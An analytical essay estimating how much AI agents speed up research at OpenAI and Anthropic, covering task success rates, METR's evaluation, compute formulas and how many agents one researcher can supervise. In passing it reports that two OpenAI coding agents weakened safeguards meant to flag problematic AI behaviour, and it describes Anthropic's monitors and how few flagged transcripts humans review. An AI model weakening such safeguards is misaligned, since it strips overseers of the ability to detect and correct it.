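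For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. One likely reason coding agents do worst at writing code is that new code has to work with a large existing system, while an agent that monitors a run mostly reads records and reports what it finds. Part of the difference may also come from how strictly each kind of work is graded, since a program that crashes has clearly failed, but a mistake in a summary can go unnoticed.

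OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on grading. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI's September report says that attendance has declined and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents may therefore save time for the colleagues who used to answer questions, as well as for the researcher who asks. A measure of one person's task time would miss the time saved for colleagues.

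### How OpenAI decided what counted as a success

OpenAI's September report describes an earlier version of the method. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome the agent could not determine. OpenAI sorted the rest by how long it estimated a person would need.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the reported success rate substantially. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier finds a clear outcome for 60, of which 28 are successes. The reported rate is 47%. If the other 40 tasks all failed, the true rate is 28%, and if they all succeeded, it is 68%. Well-specified tasks probably have clear outcomes more often, and agents tend to do better on them, so the reported rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

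The estimates of human time may also be too high. The AI model that METR used for such estimates usually gave longer times than METR's staff did. If OpenAI's estimates are too high in the same way, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would take a researcher who knows the code only about an hour.

The September report also counted a task as a success if a researcher had helped the agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI has since updated its method, so the September and November figures aren't exactly comparable. But a low autonomous success rate leaves out many tasks that an agent and a researcher finished together, with help that may have ranged from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging.

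"Researcher" is a broad term in these figures. It includes everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### Why the rate can rise without better agents

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate the agents' ability, because researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code to serve models, and that these are the only tasks delegated. The overall rate is 30% if monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, and 47% if it makes up 40%.

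Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. The company reported in September that agent use had grown for every kind of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. But the analysis counted the text that agents processed and produced, not the number of tasks, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the rise came from the new mix.

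Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of the change in difficulty, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are. OpenAI could measure improvement in the agents separately from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks.

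### The gap between benchmarks and delegated work

Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks in these records than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The task lengths he forecasts from benchmark scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

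Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. A researcher's request may also leave out something that seems obvious to her, such as which of two datasets the team no longer trusts.

Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. His figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task that a researcher can delegate without supervision. But a supervised agent can be useful with a success rate well below 80%, because delegating can save time even when the agent usually fails, as long as each attempt takes little of the researcher's time.

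### Who had the ideas behind recent models

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas in two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with all the main ideas and said AI had helped carry them out. The answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, were more mixed, according to Infobae. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

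These answers are weak evidence about how much agents contribute. They cover only the ideas that researchers remembered and thought important, and credit for an idea that emerged in a long conversation is hard to divide. People may also prefer to credit themselves. Even so, only the pretraining researchers' answers changed between two models released about two months apart, which suggests that the way their team worked had changed.

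The researchers were more critical of the agents' judgement. They thought people were still better at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also complained that agents produce "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to check closely before using it in a larger experiment. TechRadar also reports that agents have weaknesses in planning experiments and producing reliable results, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. Kirgis and colleagues found similar problems in their test, where agents did all the engineering but gave up good ideas on weak evidence.

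This limits which parts of a researcher's job agents can take over. According to TechRadar, agents have cut the work of testing experimental tools from several days to one. Someone still has to decide which tools are worth testing, and OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. That share may understate the agents' influence, since a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that one pretraining researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

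### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, which was meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development, including work that nobody delegates. The index classifies each kind of task by how much of the work AI does and how closely a person directs it, rather than counting successes.

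The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. AI that "collaborates" (AL3) can do large parts of a task under close human direction. AI that "leads" (AL4) can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

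Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude still worked under close direction on most of it. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any area it measured. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline (a series of automated processing steps), repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Because Claude asked, the task falls below AL5 by Epoch AI's definition.

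#### Claude as the rater

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its level.

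Using a separate rater guards against some mistakes, but two Claude models may misread the same evidence in the same way. The records may also be biased towards AI, because an agent leaves a written trace of everything it does, while a researcher may change the plan after a conversation without writing anything down. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods.

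A gradual improvement in Claude can also produce a steep rise in the index. If Claude used to need five corrections on a typical task and now needs one, many tasks could move from AL3 to AL4 within a few months, even if each correction took only a few minutes. The growth from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

The Rundown AI says the index weights tasks by human working time. If that means the time people spend on a task now, the tasks Claude has largely taken over get little weight, and the index understates its role. If it means the time the task would take without AI, the index may include many hours of work that nobody would have done by hand. Either way, people still have to brief Claude and check the results on the work it leads. Even if that 26% took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, people would do the whole job only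 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any time Claude saves on the tasks where it collaborates would add to that speedup.

### When delegating a task saves time

An invented example shows what OpenAI's success rates could mean for one researcher. A task takes her three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. As in the earlier example of a six-hour job, she does other useful work while the agent runs and redoes any failure by hand. With a success rate of *p*, her expected time is

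0.5 + 3(1 − *p*) hours

At a success rate of 23%, she needs 2.81 hours on average, a speedup of 1.07. At 46%, she needs 2.12 hours, a speedup of 1.42. Doubling the success rate increases the time she saves almost fivefold, from 11 minutes per task to 53, because at 23% the half hour of supervision uses up most of the gain.

Delegating breaks even when the success rate equals the supervision time divided by the time the task takes by hand, which here is half an hour divided by three hours, or 17%. The break-even rate is the same for a six-hour task that needs an hour of supervision. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was below 17% in March and above it in October, so the researcher would have lost a little time by delegating that six-hour task in March (a speedup of 0.96) and saved time in October (1.22).

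The result changes a lot if she can use part of a failed attempt, or if she accepts work that later turns out to be wrong. The table shows her expected time on the three-hour task under different assumptions, with the speedup in brackets.

| Assumption | 23% success | 46% success |
|---|---|---|
| She redoes every failure from scratch | 2.81 hours (1.07) | 2.12 hours (1.42) |
| A failed attempt saves her half of the work | 1.66 hours (1.81) | 1.31 hours (2.29) |
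| She redoes failures, and one accepted result in ten contains an error that later costs 10 hours | 3.04 hours (0.99) | 2.58 hours (1.16) |
| The same, but each error costs 20 hours | 3.27 hours (0.92) | 3.04 hours (0.99) |

Salvaging half of each failure helps her more than doubling the success rate does. Salvageable failures are probably common in practice, since many of the successful long tasks in OpenAI's September report needed an intervention. If the agent only needs a short correction, its autonomous success rate is a poor measure of how much time it saves. A failure can also take more of her time than in the example, for instance if she spends an hour trying to repair the agent's work before starting again.

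Errors she doesn't notice have the opposite effect. If she loses 20 hours to each one, working by hand would be slightly faster, even at the October success rate. She could check more carefully, but that takes time on every task. If another half hour of checking per task caught every error, her expected time at a 46% success rate would be 2.76 hours, so the extra checking would be worthwhile only if she would otherwise lose more than about 14 hours to each unnoticed error. She would also make some mistakes by hand, so only the additional errors count against the agent.

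In research, a single error can spoil several results. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised fourteen others. The three were withdrawn because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Other errors do harm that is hard to measure in hours. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

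Automatic monitoring can catch some harmful actions, but it doesn't replace checking whether the work is right. At Anthropic, one monitor examines every agent action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of those. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so neither is likely to flag an ordinary coding mistake that ruins an experiment.

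## From faster researchers to faster progress

A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because testing an idea also takes computing power. Suppose a team can prepare ten experiments a week and has enough processors to run ten. If agents let the team prepare 28, the processors can still run only ten. The researchers can now pick the best ten of 28 ideas, but they still get ten results a week.

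Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much plentiful AI labour could speed up progress. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run.

Extra labour can still get more research out of the same computing power. Researchers with more time can try an idea on a smaller model first, stop an unpromising run early, or find a bug before it wastes a run. They can also make the training code faster, as the agents did on the NanoGPT speedrun.

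### A formula for labour and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a rough formula for how the two inputs combine, which Kwa uses in his note on Anthropic's code:

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour is the researcher uplift and compute is the factor by which the laboratory's computing power has grown. To isolate the effect of AI, we hold computing power fixed, so the compute term is 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83, which he derived from the growth in merged code, then gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times the pace of progress. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa thinks an uplift that high would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding, and in July 2026 he guessed that it could happen within a year or so.

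The exponents are one forecaster's approximation. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, and people disagree about that number. If the two are poor substitutes, faster researchers will soon lack enough computing power to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives many reasons to think that labour can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates suggest.

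The table shows how much this matters, using the more general formula

pace = [0.55·*U*^ρ + 0.45]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

with *U* for the researcher uplift and σ for the elasticity.

| Researcher uplift | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Greenblatt) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55, Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic in spring 2026 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 2.83, Kwa's estimate from code | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
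| 12, from Anthropic's Slack polls | 2.02 | 3.92 | 5.55 |

The elasticity hardly matters when the uplift is small, but at an uplift of 12 the answers differ almost threefold, so this disagreement will matter more if agents keep improving. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the pace would take an uplift of 11, and no uplift could raise the pace beyond 2.2 times.

In practice, computing power also grows, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth alone raises total research input by a factor of 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, total input would be 5.1 times as large, although AI alone would only have doubled it. Some of the growth in input is needed just to keep progress steady, because improvements get harder to find. Even so, a laboratory's progress can speed up considerably before AI alone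 has doubled its pace.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Besides the staff surveys, it had scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, counts of code, and records of what the company spent on running agents. It also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, which were agreed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones.

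METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

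METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News reports some disagreement within the team, though most who worked on the project accept the doubling. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and progress's heavy dependence on growing computing power. That makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected.

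METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

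### What caused the acceleration

Besides AI, the obvious possible explanation is computing power. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it did so before October 2025 as well. If computing power triples every year, it adds the same amount to progress each year, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area of work, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

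That finding is about training compute, while Greenblatt's formula also covers the compute researchers use for experiments. Running agents also takes compute. If a lab buys more processors for them, the gain counts as help from AI, even though the lab could have used the same processors for experiments.

METR also considered causes such as hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

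The 80% is the hardest number for readers to check. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version included most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

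McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a financial interest in how outsiders saw its progress. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

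### Working back to researcher uplift

METR's figures measure the pace of progress. With some assumptions, we can use them to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become.

If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Reversing Greenblatt's formula gives a researcher uplift of 1.72^(1/0.55), or about 2.7.

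This is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which he reached by counting code. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because METR's team had also seen Anthropic's code counts and staff surveys when it judged AI's share.

The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. At the ends of METR's judged range, a pace of 1.3 gives an uplift of 1.5, and a pace of 3 gives 5.7. The central estimate falls to 2.0 if AI caused only half of the acceleration, and rises to 4.2 if labour and computing power are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5).

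Two further assumptions probably make 2.7 too low. Researchers already had some help from AI between 2024 and October 2025, so the calculation gives their uplift relative to that period rather than to having no AI. Research also takes time to reach the models that benefit from it. A model that finished training in July contains ideas that people worked on in the spring, with weaker agents than they had by October.

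The calculation also treats every point on the index as requiring the same amount of research. If later points were easier to gain, the true uplift would be lower.

### A lasting change or a single jump

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend for a while, which is one reason to doubt the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory that normally gains 14 points a year gains an extra 6 one year from a one-off improvement. Its gain that year is 20 points, 1.4 times its usual rate. If it gains 14 the next year, its two-year total is 34 points instead of 28, and the apparent acceleration drops to 1.2 times.

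Anthropic's released models were consistent with this reading. By the company's own figures, its trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 was 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line. But companies don't intend every new model to be their strongest, so Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no change in the trend, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Their scores do make a single jump less likely, but they cover only a few months and come from Anthropic.

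The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than its rate between 2023 and 2025, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

#### OpenAI's slower rise

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but its public models show much less acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is only about 1.1 times as fast as the trend for the best models from all companies since September 2024, which is 14 points a year. If the whole difference came from AI, Greenblatt's formula would give a researcher uplift of about 1.3.

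This comparison is weak evidence against a large uplift. The 14-point trend includes OpenAI's own models and a period when its researchers already had agents, so it doesn't measure progress without agents. OpenAI's rate also depends on just two scores, and such scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, runs from about 130 to 139. The comparison also omits unreleased models, which raised the estimate for Anthropic. Still, anyone who believes that agents have doubled the pace at every leading laboratory has to explain why OpenAI's released models don't show it.

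#### An earlier acceleration with a different cause

AI progress has sped up before without agents doing much of the research. Epoch AI separately analyzed four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that progress on three had accelerated, relative to a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, seem to have driven the acceleration. They showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

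A new training method can therefore change the trend for a long time, so a lasting acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. METR's baseline also covers time both before and after reasoning models arrived, so part of the contrast with the past year may come from the slower progress of earlier models. METR had internal data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods that could help separate these causes, but the public can't repeat the analysis.

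#### Tasks that are easy to check

The AECI also favours tasks that a program or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Agents have done best on work where each attempt gets a score, so they may be helping Anthropic raise benchmark scores faster than they help it build more useful models.

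*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by separating narrow abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with delegated work suggests that the two can differ widely, but a gap doesn't show which is growing faster. METR also found that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so this error could be in either direction.

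### Anthropic's own judgement

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez reports that the company plans to protect its models better against theft, and to monitor its own AI development more closely, by the time it reaches that threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and that the speedup was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident than in April because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements in the models. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes the model's tests and risks) gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5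 times, as thezvi reports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with part of the August judgement. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed by the time of the November report.

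On METR's central figures, AI has made Anthropic's pace 1.7 times as fast as it was in an earlier period, when AI was already helping a little. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in that period, the total effect would now be slightly more than a doubling. Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace therefore depends partly on the period used for comparison.

When METR's report came out on 5 November, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, before that analysis appeared, Anthropic briefly declared in a filing for the share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that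 this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and adds little evidence about how much faster Anthropic's researchers work today.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain, or it could lead to further gains as better models speed up the research behind the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the size of the further gain from one pass through it, as a fraction of the initial gain.

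Suppose models become 10% better and the product of the elasticities is 0.5. The first improvement leads to another of 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains eventually add up to about 20%. If the product is 1.2, the 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, and progress keeps accelerating. In a simple loop that uses Greenblatt's 0.55 for the link from researcher productivity to progress, a 1% better model would have to make researchers more than 1.8% more productive for the product to exceed 1. It would have to help even more if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

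In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's doubling, because AI can speed up progress a lot even when each round of gains is smaller than the last.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, data or computing power, including for experiments, would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. This is consistent with the view of the researchers who told Forethought that experiments were the main constraint, since a shortage can slow progress without stopping it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, and METR is not confident in its current view, which changed several times as it received more detailed information.

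## How many agents one person can direct

A researcher can start as many agents as her budget allows, since a short script can launch a hundred of them. She can keep far fewer busy, because every agent eventually finishes, gets stuck or needs an answer, and then waits for her. She also has to check their work, and she may be able to do that for even fewer agents. Someone who claims to direct dozens of agents may only have started them.

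### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers studied how many machines one person can keep busy more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It then needs some of the operator's time, the interaction time (IT). One robot therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

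fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If an agent works usefully for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of a person's time, so one person can keep five such agents busy. Dividing 40 by 10 and adding 1 gives the same number. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the added 1 by counting interactions. While one agent works alone, the person has time to attend to four others for 10 minutes each, which makes five in all.

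The formula assumes that the agents are identical and that none depends on another's work. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose a researcher has three of the agents above and a fourth that investigates a bug, working alone for 15 minutes and then needing 5 minutes of her attention. The four agents together take up only 85% of her time. But attending to the first three takes 30 minutes, so the fourth may have to wait 15 minutes for her. She could accept the wait or run the fourth agent when she has fewer others.

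### Lost context and queues

Typing an instruction is usually a small part of the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich list three other parts: choosing the robot that needs help, understanding its situation and planning what it should do. They think regaining context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. A researcher who returns to an agent has to remember what the experiment was testing, what she asked for and what has already failed. If that takes 5 minutes each time, every interaction lasts 15 minutes and she can keep only about 3.7 agents busy (40/15 + 1).

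Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extend the formula for drones by adding wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait for help because its operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem. Either delay could be dangerous in flight. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time, and the researcher can work with other agents meanwhile. An unnoticed problem is worse, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep spending money on useless experiments.

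Queues form even when a person has enough time on average, because agents don't finish at regular intervals. The table applies a standard queueing model to the same agents, with neglect times averaging 40 minutes and interaction times averaging 10. The model assumes that both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that regaining context takes no extra time.

| Agents | Share of the person's time in use | Interactions per hour | Average number of agents waiting |
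|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 97% | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 6.0 | 11.0 |

With five agents, the number the simple formula allows, one is waiting on average. Going from 5 agents to 16 increases the number of interactions by only a quarter and leaves 11 agents waiting. The person also has no slack for unexpected problems. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, a person reaches that level with about four agents.

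Cummings and Mitchell point out that even the longer formula gives only an upper limit. Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that the older models overestimate fan-out, partly because their variables do not separate what a robot can do from how people behave.

### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tried to measure neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random in a maze and timing how long it made progress towards a goal. This overestimated how long people would leave the robot alone. Users often saw a dead end coming and redirected it early, or gave it short, safe goals because they didn't trust it to find its way.

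The researchers therefore used activity time, which is how long a robot made progress before it stopped or received a new command. Dividing activity time by interaction time gives the average number of robots at work. For coding agents that pause while someone reads their results, this version gives 40/10 = 4 agents at work. The simple formula gives 5 because it also counts the agent the person is attending to.

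In one set of races, eight people competed for cash prizes, each using up to 18 robots to find ten targets in a maze. They could see only the parts of the maze where a robot had been. A second competition had fewer obstacles. Olsen and Wood took the average number of active robots as the fan-out.

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when it meets an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
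| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots and an easier task both raised fan-out, but even with the best robots in the easier maze, half of the 18 robots were idle on average. In earlier tests without prizes, some participants kept fewer robots active than they clearly could have, and Olsen and Wood observed that supervising several robots was more demanding than supervising one. Nobody in those tests worked for more than two hours, so the tests don't show what a person could keep up every day for months.

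In another competition, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached obstacles sooner. A high fan-out can therefore mean that the machines are slow. Similarly, if agents take twice as long to produce the same results, a researcher can keep more of them running but gets no more work done.

With the robots that bounced off obstacles, people kept 4.4 robots active at the slowest speed and 1.6 at the fastest. The estimated effort per interaction was about 40% higher at the slowest speed. Olsen and Wood think this is because people with more active robots had to spend longer monitoring them and switching between them. If the same happens with AI agents, a researcher will need more time for each agent as she adds more.

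Cummings and Mitchell studied lapses of attention by having each participant supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets within set times. The drones flew their planned routes without help, while the participant dealt with unexpected events and ordered them to arm and fire. When the researchers included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, their prediction of how many drones a person could handle fell by up to 67%. The drones waited mainly because operators had failed to notice that they needed attention. The prediction fell by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

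These lapses can happen when operators are overloaded, or when they have too little to do and become bored or complacent. Cummings and Mitchell add that someone who has handed most decisions to a machine may not understand an unusual situation well enough to tell whether the machine is handling it correctly. So more reliable agents would raise neglect time but could also make the remaining failures harder to catch.

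The participants always had four drones, so the 67% comes from a model rather than from comparing people with different numbers of drones. In earlier simulation studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, the number of aircraft one operator could control ranged from 1 to 12, depending partly on the automation.

None of these numbers applies directly to research. An agent can pause safely and leaves a written record, which should help one person handle more of them. But a drone operator can see on a map that a drone is off course, while a researcher may have to read the code to see that an agent has tested the wrong thing.

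### How many agents OpenAI's researchers run

iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than 10% ran at least 16. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) says the four-agent figure refers to peak use, so someone who runs four agents for ten minutes and one for the rest of the day would count towards the two-thirds.

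The figures probably also include sub-agents. OpenAI said in its September report that its counts of concurrent agents included them, and the October figures seem to update the same measure. A researcher who starts two agents, each of which launches seven sub-agents, would count as running 16 agents, though she might have only two results to read.

If she had started all 16 agents herself and each needed 10 minutes of attention at a time, keeping them all busy would require each one to work usefully alone for two and a half hours between interactions. That is possible for some tasks, such as monitoring a training run, but on work that needs frequent correction, most of the 16 would be waiting for her.

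OpenAI also measures running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. That is about 46 hours of running time a day, or an average of 1.9 agents running around the clock. Most researchers reached a peak of four or more agents, well above that average.

In August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure leaves out weekends on the human side, so it is not directly comparable with the one from two months earlier. For people who work five days a week, it equals about 2.2 agent-workdays per calendar day, which means running time per researcher grew roughly 2.6-fold in those two months. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that the 3.1 includes the running time of sub-agents, but OpenAI's report mentions including sub-agents only in the number of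 agents running at once.

The heaviest users account for much of this activity. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for skilled work, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human time. OpenAI presumably spends less than it charges customers to run its own models.

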